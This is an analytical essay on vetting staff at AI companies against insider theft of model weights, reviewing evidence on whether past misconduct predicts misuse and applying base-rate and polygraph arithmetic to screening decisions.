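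President Trump has offered some help of this kind. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with AI companies to protect their most advanced technology. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing intelligence about threats, and joint exercises in which government experts attack a company's defences. The memorandum does not explain what the help with vetting would involve. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that companies are free to decline.

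The agencies' 120 days ran out on 3 October. No agency or AI company seems to have announced a vetting arrangement under the memorandum since then. There may be none, or the parties may prefer not to advertise one. In the meantime a company has to judge its own vetting, which is hard to do from the results because a check that can't detect foreign intelligence contacts will flag very few people. Delaney and colleagues would treat a low number of flagged employees as reassuring, provided that the vetting is thorough and the company deters misuse. They also propose that companies report every breach of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm. A regulator would learn more from these reports, since they concern what employees have done.

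### Should companies be allowed to check in secret?

Privacy and employment laws also limit what a company may do with the information it can find. Most leading US AI companies are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer commissions a background report from an outside firm. The employer must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry will cover, get her written permission, and let her request a copy.

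Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security quotes him as saying that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". If the applicant is working for a foreign service, a copy would show her handlers what the investigators noticed and what they missed, and the next applicant would come better prepared.

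The argument for keeping the law is that background reports contain mistakes. An investigator may confuse the applicant with someone of the same name, or mistake a cousin's job at a foreign state university for a link to that country's government. Unless she can read the report and correct it, the company turns her down and never learns that it was wrong. Such mistakes would fall mostly on people with relatives and careers abroad, who make up a large share of AI researchers. Secrecy would also let employers avoid explaining their decisions, which would give them an incentive to call as many jobs as possible sensitive.

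Just Security's article suggests that Congress override only the procedural duties that cause the trouble, and only for a defined set of sensitive AI roles. It also describes an option that wouldn't require changing the law, in which the government would keep the counterintelligence information and send the company only a recommendation about access. That would be safer than letting private firms compile secret files, because the evidence would stay with people who already have to protect it. But if an applicant were refused, neither she nor the company could examine the evidence. An executive order gives people who are refused a government clearance some right to a review. Before Congress takes away an applicant's right to see her report, it should give her a comparable right to have someone independent of the employer read the evidence and hear her answer.

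## Does past conduct predict misuse of access?

People who vet applicants assume that past conduct is some guide to how an applicant will use access. Nobody seems to have tested this on the staff of AI companies. Researchers have tested it on stockbrokers, police officers, chief executives, soldiers and call-centre workers, with mixed results. People who have broken rules at work are several times more likely than their colleagues to break them in future, at least for some years. A criminal record from outside work is a weaker guide, and studies of debt have produced conflicting results.

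### Financial advisers who offend again

The best data come from American finance, where the industry's regulator publishes every adviser's disciplinary record. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only six of the regulator's twenty-three kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including complaints that ended in a payment to the customer and dismissals after an allegation. They left out personal bankruptcies and complaints that failed.

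In a given year, 0.6% of advisers received a new misconduct record. Some firms tolerate more misconduct than others, so Egan and colleagues compared advisers who already had a record with other advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a record were 2.4 percentage points more likely to receive a new one that year, which made their risk about five times the average.

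A small group of advisers also accounted for much of the misconduct. Among registered advisers with a record, 27% had offended at least twice, compared with about 2% if complaints were distributed at random. About 1% of doctors face a malpractice case each year, but more than half face one eventually, so a single case reveals little about a doctor. Misconduct among advisers is nearly as common in any one year, yet only about 8% of advisers ever have a record of it.

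The risk fell with time. In the first year after an offence, 11% of these advisers offended again. By the fifth year the figure was about 4%, and by the ninth it was 1.5%, still more than twice the average. Part of the early peak may be an artefact, since one dishonest scheme can produce complaints in two successive years, but that can't explain a raised risk nine years later. Customers and supervisors may also watch known offenders more closely and so catch more of their misconduct. The decline may not mean that offenders reformed, because about a quarter of them leave the industry within a year, and the rate would fall if the worst ones left.

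The firm also matters. Misconduct was nearly 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record of misconduct. About half of offenders left their firm within a year, but 44% of those who left soon joined another, often one that already employed more offenders than most. An adviser who cheats clients at two firms in a row may be dishonest, but he may also have sought out a second employer that would tolerate it.

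By a rough calculation from these figures, the 7% of advisers with a record commit about a third of each year's new misconduct. A firm that rejected all of them would still have to deal with the other two thirds, which comes from advisers with clean records.

### Cheating at home and cheating at work

Security investigators also ask about private life, on the theory that someone who deceives their family may deceive their employer. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, tested this using customer records that hackers released in 2015 from Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people who want affairs. They matched names and credit-card addresses from the site to people in several professions, then compared those who had got into trouble at work with others of similar age in the same line of work or the same area.

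| Group | Had a paid account: people with misconduct | Had a paid account: comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago police officers (960 in each group) | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Financial advisers (1,319 in each group) | 3.3% | 1.4% |
| Defendants in federal fraud lawsuits, compared with advisers (613 in each group) | 4.1% | 2.3% |

Police officers with a paid account had about 2.4 times the odds of misconduct of those without one. For advisers, the odds were 2.2 times as high, and 3.2 times as high among those with no earlier misconduct. This last result means that private behaviour added information that the professional record did not contain.

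Yet an employer could hardly have used this for screening, because even a sign that doubles the odds of misconduct is nearly useless if very few offenders show it. The police figures represent about 28 officers with accounts in one group and about 12 in the other. More than 97% of the officers with misconduct had no paid account, so a police force that rejected every customer of the site would have kept nearly all of its problem officers. The police model scored 0.003 on a common measure of statistical fit, where 0 means the model explains nothing and 1 means it explains everything.

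The site's customers may also differ from other unfaithful people. Griffin and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 40% of men have an affair at some point, and only a small minority of those men would pay a website to arrange it. An affair might still concern a security team because an outsider could use it for blackmail, but that concern is about pressure on the person, and it disappears if the spouse already knows.

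The same study looked at the top executives of public companies. In a typical year, 5.6% of companies had to correct their financial statements or faced a class action from shareholders. The risk was twice as high if the chief executive or finance chief had paid for the site. It made no difference whether other senior executives had accounts on the site. One possible reason is that they had less power over the financial statements. If so, a tendency to dishonesty shows up at work only where the job gives someone the means to act on it.

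In *Executives' 'Off-the-Job' Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014) examined executives' records of legal offences such as drunk driving, domestic violence and traffic violations. Chief executives and finance chiefs with a record were more likely to be named later by the financial regulator for fraudulent reporting. A chief executive's record was not related to fraud by other people at the company, or to honest mistakes in its accounts.

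Davidson and colleagues also looked at executives who owned luxury cars, boats or houses. These executives were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but fraud by their colleagues and honest errors were both more common at their companies, increasingly so the longer the executives stayed. The researchers take this as a sign of loose management. Luxury purchases would therefore have given a security officer more reason to check an executive's colleagues than to suspect the executive of fraud.

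These results call for some caution. Background checks are expensive, so the samples were small, and Davidson and colleagues deliberately included a high proportion of companies that had misreported. They could study only frauds that the regulator caught. Companies with weak controls may also attract or choose executives with a record, although the results held up when the researchers allowed for this in several ways.

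Another approach is to ask people about themselves. *Moral character in the workplace* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2014) combined a large one-off survey with two three-month diary studies. One of the diary studies sent 14 surveys to more than 1,500 American adults in many occupations and also asked their coworkers what they had seen. People with what the researchers call high moral character scored well on traits including honesty-humility (sincerity and a lack of greed), guilt proneness (a tendency to feel bad about doing wrong even if nobody finds out) and self-control. Employees who scored low on such traits did more harm at work over the following weeks, according to both themselves and their coworkers.

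Because coworkers agreed, this is more convincing than a survey that relies entirely on self-reports. But unlike job applicants and spies, the participants had no reason to lie about their personalities.

### Criminal records and debts

Studies so far suggest that people who commit misconduct in one part of life are more likely to commit it in another, but research on employees with criminal records is more reassuring.

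The US armed forces normally reject people with serious criminal records, but they can grant waivers. Lundquist, Pager and Strader (2018), in *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, followed 1.3 million people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. Recruits with felony waivers left early no more often than recruits with clean records, and they were promoted faster. They were slightly more likely to be discharged for committing an offence.

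A felony conviction may still be useful information for an employer. The armed forces reviewed each of these applicants individually and turned many away, so the study describes people whom officers had already judged to be good risks. It is better evidence that employers can look past a conviction after a careful review than that they can skip the review.

In *Criminal background and job performance*, Minor, Persico and Weiss (2018) studied workers in sales and customer service, many of them at call centres. Those with a criminal record stayed longer and were less likely to quit, perhaps because they had fewer other job offers. In sales, they were fired for misconduct more often than their colleagues. In customer service, the difference was smaller and less certain. Minor and colleagues suspected, based on the workers' personality tests, that something about sales work produced the difference.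 Salespeople often earn commission, which gives them a reason to mislead customers, and those with a record may be more tempted if they need the money.

How long ago an offence took place also matters. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) tracks people first arrested in New York State in 1980 to find how long they must stay out of trouble before their risk of another arrest falls to that of the general population of the same age. For those first arrested at eighteen, it took about 7.7 years after a robbery, 4.3 after an aggravated assault and 3.8 after a burglary. On this evidence, someone who committed a burglary at eighteen and applies for a job at thirty, with no arrests since, is about as likely to be arrested as other people her age. It takes longer to approach the risk level of people who have never been arrested, because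 the general population includes many offenders.

An old professional offence still doubles an adviser's risk after nine years, while a burglar's risk returns to normal in four. This is partly because advisers are compared with other advisers, most of whom have clean records, while burglars are compared with the general population of young adults, where clean records are less common. Advisers who offend also tend to stay in the same kind of work, with the same clients to cheat and the same commissions to gain, whereas a burglar who becomes an engineer has left behind the friends, neighbourhood and shortage of money that went with the burglary. Egan and colleagues found that when advisers offend again, they are 8 to 19 percentage points more likely to commit a particular kind of offence if they have committed it before.

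Evidence about debt is thinner. *Do Job Applicant Credit Histories Predict Performance Appraisal Ratings or Termination Decisions?* (Bryan and Palmer, 2012) found that credit histories predicted neither. *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores* (Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues, 2012) found that people with good credit scores did their jobs somewhat better, but did not find that they broke fewer rules. Both samples were small. *The Relationship Between Financial History and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Oppler, Lyons and colleagues, 2008) used a larger sample and found that employees with financial problems were more likely to misbehave at work.

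One reason for the disagreement may be that credit reports don't separate people whose debts came from gambling from those whose debts came from illness. The clearance system sensibly asks how the debt arose, as it did with the applicant who borrowed after losing her job. Whether debt leaves someone open to bribery is a separate question that depends on their present situation, so a pay rise might change the answer.

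### Why estimates for integrity tests differ

Employers who can't look far into an applicant's past sometimes use an integrity test, a questionnaire meant to identify applicants who will steal, skip work or break rules. Some tests have direct questions about theft, including whether the applicant has ever stolen from an employer. Others measure traits such as dependability without making their purpose obvious.

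Two large reviews reached very different conclusions about how well integrity tests predict behaviour at work. Both report correlations, where 0 means that test scores don't predict later behaviour at all and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) pooled 665 correlations from earlier research. It estimated a correlation of 0.41 with job performance and 0.47 with counterproductive behaviour, which includes theft, absence and disciplinary trouble. Both figures are high for a hiring test. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) estimated only 0.15 for job performance and 0.32 for counterproductive behaviour.

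The two reviews used partly different studies. Much of the evidence in the earlier one came from unpublished work by companies that sell the tests. Van Iddekinge and colleagues excluded studies that did not meet professional standards, which left 104. Even among these, the correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.27 when a test's publisher had done the research and 0.12 when someone else had. Publishers may know better how to use their own tests, but they also have an obvious motive to leave disappointing results unpublished.

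The correlation between test scores and misconduct depends even more on how a study measures misconduct. It was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used the employer's records, and 0.11 when they asked other people. Someone who admits to stealing on a test, or lies about it, will probably do the same on a survey, so the two answers can agree without either being a good guide to what he does.

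Employers' records have the opposite fault: they miss most petty theft, so they make a good test look worse than it is. The true figure for actual behaviour probably lies between 0.15 and 0.42.

The reviews also handled rejected applicants differently. If a company hires only people who pass the test, researchers never see how the others would have behaved, and the scores of those hired are so similar that the test appears to predict little. Statisticians can adjust for this if they know how much narrower the range of scores is among those hired. Ones and colleagues made larger adjustments than Van Iddekinge and colleagues, who thought the data needed for them were sparse. When Van Iddekinge's team tried such an adjustment as an illustration, their estimate for job performance rose only from 0.15 to 0.18, so these adjustments can't account for most of the gap between the reviews. Ones and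 colleagues defended their higher figures in a published reply.

The lower figures seem safer for planning at a company that guards model weights. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. A hostile state could also coach its recruit on the answers, which is help an ordinary shoplifter doesn't get.

### Is character stable enough to judge?

These numbers relate to an old dispute about whether people have a general character at all. In the 1920s Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal when they thought nobody could tell. In one test, the researchers secretly copied pupils' answers before the pupils marked their own papers with an answer key, then checked who had changed them. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928) they reported that a child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another,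 with an average correlation of about 0.23 between any two tests. They concluded that honesty was mostly a set of separate habits, each tied to a particular kind of situation.

The psychologist Walter Mischel extended this doubt to other traits in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), arguing that behaviour in one situation seldom correlates above about 0.30 with behaviour in a different one. The philosopher John Doris applied this finding to ethics in *Lack of Character* (2002). He thinks that people have narrow traits, such as being honest about money among friends, but few of the broad virtues that moral philosophers since Aristotle have described. He advises people to avoid tempting situations, because their good character may not hold up in them. An institution that follows this advice would put less effort into judging people and more into arranging their work so that they face fewer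 temptations.

Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that the critics were looking at single acts. What someone does on one occasion depends on her mood, luck and many details of the moment, but these accidents tend to cancel out when researchers average her behaviour over many occasions. Epstein had students record their feelings and actions every day for several weeks. One day was a poor guide to another, but the average of many days closely matched the average of many others.

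A standard formula gives the size of this effect. If behaviour on one occasion has a correlation of *r* with behaviour on another, then the averages of two sets of *k* occasions have a correlation of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 between single tests, the correlation between the averages of two sets of nine tests would be 0.73. Honesty therefore looks like a solid trait when one compares averages, even though comparing single tests from the same data makes it seem that no such trait exists.

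In *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (1982), Mischel and Philip Peake objected that averaging the same behaviour over many days only shows that people have stable habits. A student who comes to class on time in September will probably do so in October, but her punctuality doesn't show whether she keeps neat notes. In their own study of college students, different kinds of conscientious behaviour were still only weakly related. This matters for vetting because an employer usually wants to use one kind of behaviour (paying bills) to predict another (guarding files).

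Griffin and colleagues say their results count against the view that ethics depends mostly on the situation. The results do show that private and professional conduct are related. But the sceptics' low correlations, if correct, would also imply roughly a doubling of the odds, so the two camps could accept the same findings and disagree only about whether to call them large.

Epstein's point means that a company shouldn't read much into one ordinary lapse. An engineer who once shared a password on a busy afternoon has done what many careful people occasionally do. If she has shared it six times and ignored two warnings, the circumstances of the moment no longer explain it. Some single acts are more informative because harmless people almost never do them. If someone secretly copied a former employer's source code the night before she resigned, a new employer can learn a good deal about her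 from that one act.

Averaging many past acts makes the record more reliable, but it can only partly predict a single act such as a theft of model weights, which also depends on the chance circumstances of the occasion. If the correlation between single acts is 0.23, the average of nine earlier acts has a correlation of about 0.41 with the next one, and a complete record of everything the person had ever done would raise that only to about 0.48. An employer can therefore know quite well who is generally dishonest without being able to predict who will steal this year.

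### What the records of American spies looked like

PERSEREC, a personnel security research centre in the US Department of Defense, has the largest collection of serious insider cases. Katherine Herbig's study for the centre, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers more than two hundred people. Nearly all of them seem to have joined the government without intending to harm it. The known exception is Ana Montes, who was already working for Cuba when she became an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. The others developed their motives later, when they ran short of money, came to resent their employer or grew attached to another country.

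An earlier PERSEREC study by Herbig and Wiskoff, *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens* (2002), found that about a quarter of the spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death in the family, in the months before they first tried to spy.

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when a divorce had left him worried about money. When he was hired at twenty-one, he looked like thousands of other young men. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report on the case, the worst thing investigators had learned about him by then was that he and a friend had drunkenly "borrowed" a shop's delivery bicycle. He later became known for heavy drinking and for spending far beyond his salary. Bunn and Sagan (2014) note in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that he passed lie detector tests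 while he was spying.

John Walker's case seems to be only weak evidence that past conduct predicts misuse of access. He committed burglaries as a teenager and joined the US Navy in 1955 to avoid punishment. In 1967, with a failing bar and growing debts, he began selling naval codes to the Soviet Union, and he continued for about seventeen years. His early crimes look like a warning in hindsight, but he served in the Navy for twelve years before he began spying. Nobody has counted the other young men who enlisted to avoid punishment and went on to serve honestly.

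Nuclear facilities have had similar surprises. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, was described by Bunn and Sagan as a trusted, longtime employee. In many of the non-nuclear cases they studied, nobody saw any sign that an employee was untrustworthy until long after hiring. They warn managers about the halo effect, the habit of assuming that people we like are also honest.

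Some psychologists therefore treat a person's history as only the first stage of a "critical path", on which stress and an employer's clumsy response may later push a vulnerable employee towards doing harm.

### How far this applies to AI companies

Like the incidents at AI companies, the spy cases lack a comparison group. Suppose that a quarter of American spies had a crisis shortly before they began spying. If a quarter of their loyal colleagues also had one in the same year, a crisis would be no use as a warning sign. If only 5% did, crises would be five times as common among spies and worth noticing. Researchers have rarely studied loyal employees closely enough to say which is true. Bunn and Sagan's cases have the same weakness, because they chose cases in which security had failed. The studies of advisers and police officers are more useful here because they compare offenders with similar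 people who did not offend.

Screening also distorts the evidence. If a company rejects everyone caught stealing by a former employer, any employee who later steals will have a clean record. A researcher who studied that company would conclude that past theft predicts nothing, even though the company had already used past theft to reject applicants. Almost everyone in the PERSEREC files who held a clearance had passed an investigation, and officers had approved every soldier with a felony waiver. Weak results from such groups don't show that vetting is useless, but they do suggest that a company that has already turned away the obvious risks will gain little by checking everyone else for milder versions of the same faults.

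The most serious problem is that these studies mostly predict something unlike the theft of an AI model. Misconduct is common enough among advisers for Egan and colleagues to measure the risk. They cite a yearly corruption rate of less than 0.01% among American public employees, compared with 0.6% for misconduct among advisers. Espionage is rarer still, with some two hundred known cases among more than twenty million people who held clearances. Researchers can't build a reliable statistical model from so few cases, especially when the motives range from debt to ideology.

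Serious acts may also come from different people than minor misconduct does. Davidson and colleagues read drunk driving and traffic offences as signs of poor self-control, which might well lead someone to fiddle expenses or lose her temper. But stealing a model's weights could take months of planning, a buyer and the patience to copy files slowly enough to escape notice, so someone with excellent self-control would be better at it. An engineer who leaks documents because she believes her company is hiding a danger might score very well on guilt proneness and concern for others, since these traits are why her conscience troubles her. A test of moral character would not have identified her as a risk, whether or not she is right to leak.

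### Which past conduct is worth knowing about

Recent, repeated and deliberate misuse of access in a similar job is the most informative thing a company could learn about an applicant. In the adviser data, earlier misconduct at work raised the risk fivefold, the effect was strongest in the first years, and offenders tended to repeat the same kind of offence. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be an engineer who copied confidential files when leaving her last employer, or who kept bypassing the controls on a code repository after her manager told her to stop.

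Misconduct in earlier jobs is also the hardest part of a candidate's past for a company to learn about. The AI industry has no public register of misconduct like the one in finance. Former employers often confirm little more than dates and job titles because they fear a lawsuit, and those that settled privately with an employee who stole from them may have agreed not to disclose it. A criminal check is much easier to buy, but it covers conduct that has less to do with the job. Even good information doesn't guarantee a good decision, since many financial firms hired people whose records of misconduct were public.

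A deliberate lie during vetting should probably count heavily too, as it does for a security clearance. A single conviction from ten years ago should count much less, particularly if the applicant has worked steadily since. Debts and affairs mean little unless investigators know how they came about and whether anyone could exploit them. A clean record deserves less credit than it usually gets, because almost every applicant has one, and so did most of the people who later became spies.

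This ranking draws on evidence from finance, policing and the armed forces, and nobody can quantify any of it for AI staff. The fivefold increase is a relative risk, so nobody can convert it into a probability for one engineer without knowing how common misuse is. AI companies could learn more by studying minor security breaches, which are frequent enough to count. They could record who copied a restricted file to a laptop or shared a login, compare those employees with colleagues who had the same access, and check whether the two groups' histories at hiring differed. They would still have to guess whether the people who commit minor breaches are the ones who would sell a model.

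## What do base rates do to a judgement about one person?

Suppose a company gives 2,000 people access to something valuable and two of them would misuse it, a base rate of 0.1%. The company buys a check that flags 80% of real offenders (its sensitivity) and 10% of harmless people (its false-positive rate). These numbers are invented, and they make the check more accurate than the studies of police officers and financial advisers would justify.

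If the check flags an engineer, the chance that she is one of the two offenders is less than 1%. Many people would guess that she probably is one, because the check catches 80% of offenders. On average it flags 1.6 of the two offenders, but it also flags 10% of the 1,998 harmless people, or about 200. She is therefore one of about 201 flagged people, nearly all of them harmless.

Ten such companies would have 20,000 people and 20 offenders between them. The check would flag 16 of the offenders and 1,998 of the 19,980 harmless people, so 0.8% of the 2,014 people flagged would be offenders. This share is called the positive predictive value, and it is the number that matters to someone deciding what to do about the engineer.

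Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, is the same calculation in general form. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, the positive predictive value is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The numerator is the share of all staff who are offenders and get flagged. The denominator adds the share who are harmless and get flagged. Here that gives 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.0999), or 0.8% again.

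The calculation is quicker with odds. Before the check, the odds that the engineer is an offender are 1 to 999. An offender is eight times as likely as a harmless person to be flagged (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 999. Statisticians call this multiplier the likelihood ratio. The check does provide information, because a flag makes her about eight times as likely as the average employee to be an offender, and a pass would have cut her risk to about 1 in 4,500. But even after a flag, her risk is below 1%. The same arithmetic applies to software that raises alarms about how employees use their computers.

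In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) considered the tests that psychologists used to classify patients. They argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The company's check fails this standard. The company would judge only 90% of the 2,000 people correctly if it believed the check, compared with 99.9% if it assumed that everyone was harmless.

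Meehl and Rosen complained that they could hardly evaluate most tests, because base rates were "virtually never reported". *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*, reports that they also noticed colleagues confusing a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. The paper adds that people in later experiments made some use of base rates, but only when the experimenter supplied them, and that even irrelevant base rates then swayed their answers. Nobody supplies a base rate to a security officer reading an applicant's file.

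Meehl and Rosen's standard treats every mistake as equally bad, though. A company would rather investigate several honest engineers than miss one theft of its model weights, so it also has to consider how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### The polygraph at two settings

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this reasoning to the polygraph, a test that the US government uses on its own staff. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The Department of Energy was using the test to screen employees at its laboratories, and a committee of scientists worked out what would happen if 10,000 employees, including ten spies, took it.

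The committee assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would have a more suspicious result than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. It then calculated the outcomes for two thresholds, one strict about whom to pass and one lenient.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Share of those failing who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
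| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

Suppose each examinee gets a score for how deceptive the charts look. Spies tend to score higher, but some honest people are nervous and some spies are calm, so the scores overlap. Neither setting works well because lowering the failing score to catch more spies also fails more loyal employees, and raising it to spare loyal employees lets more spies through.

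The National Research Council drew this trade-off as a curve in its review of 52 sets of laboratory results. Each point on the curve pairs a sensitivity with a false-positive rate, and changing the threshold only moves the result to another point on the same curve. To reduce misses and false positives at the same time, the examiner needs a better test, which has a higher curve.

The lenient setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be right 99.9% of the time. Passing at that setting is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy, since eight of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 0.08%, compared with 0.1% of all employees.

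Real results would probably be worse, because the committee assumed more accuracy than it thought the polygraph had. The 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy all involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes, in which a liar knows exactly what he is lying about. Screening questions are vaguer, so an employee who has to say whether she ever revealed classified information may worry about a conversation she half remembers. A trained spy may also be able to control the responses the machine measures.

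The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It thought the test might still deter people or prompt confessions, since those effects depend on people believing that it works. But it warned that the same belief could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

If agencies used the polygraph at all, the committee wanted a failed test to lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to a decision about someone's job. Doctors use crude screening tests this way, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate test, and agencies have no such test to use after a polygraph.

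Following up flags can still save money. Investigating the 201 flagged people in the first example at $5,000 each would cost about $1 million, a tenth of the cost of investigating all 2,000. Investigating flagged people works for finding someone who has already copied files, but much less well for predicting who will copy them in three years, because an investigator can't find traces of something that hasn't happened.

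### From the group to one applicant

Financial advisers who had broken the rules were five times as likely as the average adviser to break them again. Suppose an applicant who broke the rules in a previous job is also five times as likely as average to misuse her access. If the average risk over her time at the company is 0.1%, hers is 0.5%. Out of 1,000 applicants like her, five would misuse their access and 995 would not.

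A manager could truthfully describe her as five times as risky as the average applicant, or as 99.5% likely to do no harm. The first description will probably get her rejected and the second will probably get her hired, so a vetting report should contain both.

Using her record at all means comparing her with other people, because her earlier misconduct is a warning only if people with similar records tend to offend again. Someone who ignores the base rate still makes that comparison, but guesses the number. It may seem unfair to hold other people's conduct against her, since she herself will either misuse her access or not. That concern gives the company a reason to find out more about her. If she reported her own mistake and has worked without trouble for ten years since, she belongs to a narrower group whose risk may be close to average.

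If 0.1% of people are offenders, a sign would have to be about a thousand times as common among offenders as among harmless people to make it more likely than not that someone showing it is an offender. Among 2,000 people, two of them offenders, a sign shown by 80% of offenders would have to appear in fewer than two of the 1,998 harmless people. Secretly sending model weights to a private server might meet this standard, but debt, a bad reference or a high questionnaire score would fall far short.

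### When refusing her still makes sense

A company can accept all of this and still have good reason to turn her down. Suppose misuse of the post would cost the company $1 billion. Her risk is 0.4 percentage points above average, which adds $4 million to the company's expected loss. If a candidate of average risk could do the job almost as well, hiring him instead would be worth up to that much to the company, even if it didn't believe that she would steal anything.

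This is a good argument, and it helps explain why the government resolves doubts about a security clearance against the applicant. But the result depends on the company's alternatives. If she is one of the few people who can do the work, and leaving the post empty would cost $10 million, the same calculation favours hiring her. The calculation also assumes she could do the full $1 billion of damage. If the company organised its work so that only one attempt in twenty succeeded, her extra risk would cost it $200,000.

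The calculation leaves out the harm that rejection does to her. She loses one job if a single company prefers another candidate, but she may lose her career if every AI company buys the same vetting report and makes the same calculation, even though she would almost certainly have done nothing wrong. A company that rejects her on these grounds should record that it preferred someone else for a critical post, not that she failed vetting, because another employer would read a failure as a finding about her honesty.

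When the stakes are large enough, the argument also justifies far more than most people would accept. Herbig's study of American spies counts 191 men and 18 women, and notes that about four times as many men as women hold government and military jobs with access to secrets. On those figures, men with access spied more than twice as often as women with access. If the same ratio held at a company with a base rate of 0.1%, choosing a woman over a man for the critical post would be worth about $700,000. Few people would think that a fair reason to reject a man, and in most cases it would be illegal. So a company needs to limit which facts it uses on grounds other than their calculated value. A candidate's own misconduct is a more defensible reason for rejection than their sex, because misconduct is a choice.

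### Two bad signs, or one sign twice?

Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent, meaning that harmless people who trip one check are no more likely than other harmless people to trip the next, and that the same holds among offenders. The likelihood ratios then multiply. Tripping two checks like the one in the first example would raise a person's odds of being an offender from 1:999 to 64:999, a risk of about 6%. Tripping three would raise the risk to about 34%.

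Across the ten companies, the first check flags 16 offenders and 1,998 harmless people. An independent second check of those people flags about 13 offenders and 200 harmless people, and a third leaves about 10 offenders and 20 harmless people. That list is short enough to investigate thoroughly, but it misses about half of the 20 offenders because they passed at least one check.

Signs that share a cause don't multiply in this way. Lang's *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* (2022) gives the example of an employee with slurred speech, an unsteady walk and signs of confusion. A supervisor might count three signs of drunkenness, but low blood sugar in a person with diabetes can cause all three. Similarly, a manager with a grudge might give an engineer a bad reference, put a warning in her file and complain about her to a colleague, who repeats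 the complaint to the investigator. The investigator then has three negative reports that all rest on the manager's opinion.

If the second sign just repeats the first, the engineer's risk stays at 0.8%, and an investigator who multiplies the ratios will wrongly put it at 6%. Often the signs overlap only partly. Suppose that, because of a shared cause, the second check flags 90% of the offenders and 50% of the harmless people whom the first check flagged. The second flag then multiplies the odds by 1.8, and the risk rises to about 1.4%.

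Suspicion can itself produce apparent signs of guilt. The National Research Council reports evidence that truthful people may react to a polygraph much as liars do when others believe they are guilty. Suppose a security officer sends someone for a polygraph because of a rumour, and the examiner lets her see that he believes it. If she fails, the rumour may be part of the cause, and the officer would then be wrong to treat the test as confirmation.

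A company should therefore ask whether each new sign would probably have appeared anyway, given the signs it already has. An old court judgment for debt adds little to a credit report that lists the same debt. A log showing that she copied restricted files adds much more, because it comes from a different source and concerns different conduct. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine several kinds of screening, but it found no serious studies of how well this works for security. No company should claim that multiplying such ratios gives a precise probability.

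### How many insiders betray their employers?

Nobody knows the true base rate at AI companies, and the best-documented comparison is American espionage. Lang, who directed PERSEREC, puts the rate of known spies among clearance holders since the Second World War at about 1 in 100,000, which is one hundredth of the 0.1% used in the examples. For the true rate among them to reach 0.1%, the count would have to have missed 99 out of every 100 spies.

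Herbig's list certainly misses some spies. She writes that there are undoubtedly more cases the government has not made public, and still more that nobody has uncovered. Some of the people she added between 2008 and 2015 had begun spying long before. Prosecutors often accept a guilty plea to a lesser charge, such as mishandling classified documents, to avoid discussing secrets in open court. Herbig includes these people if there is clear evidence that they spied, but a simple count of espionage convictions would miss them. But her list also includes people who held no clearance, so dividing the whole list by the number of clearance holders makes the rate look too high.

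The number of clearance holders is uncertain too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) lists 4,243,937 people as eligible for classified information in October 2019, but only 2,949,756 of them had access. The others had passed their investigations but had no access to secrets they could sell. Leaving them out raises the estimated rate by 44%.

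Even these exact-looking figures may be wrong. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), by Congress's auditors at GAO, examined 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee clearances at seven agencies in 2024, including the number of people with a clearance. It found that 63% of the statistics were inaccurate or incomplete.

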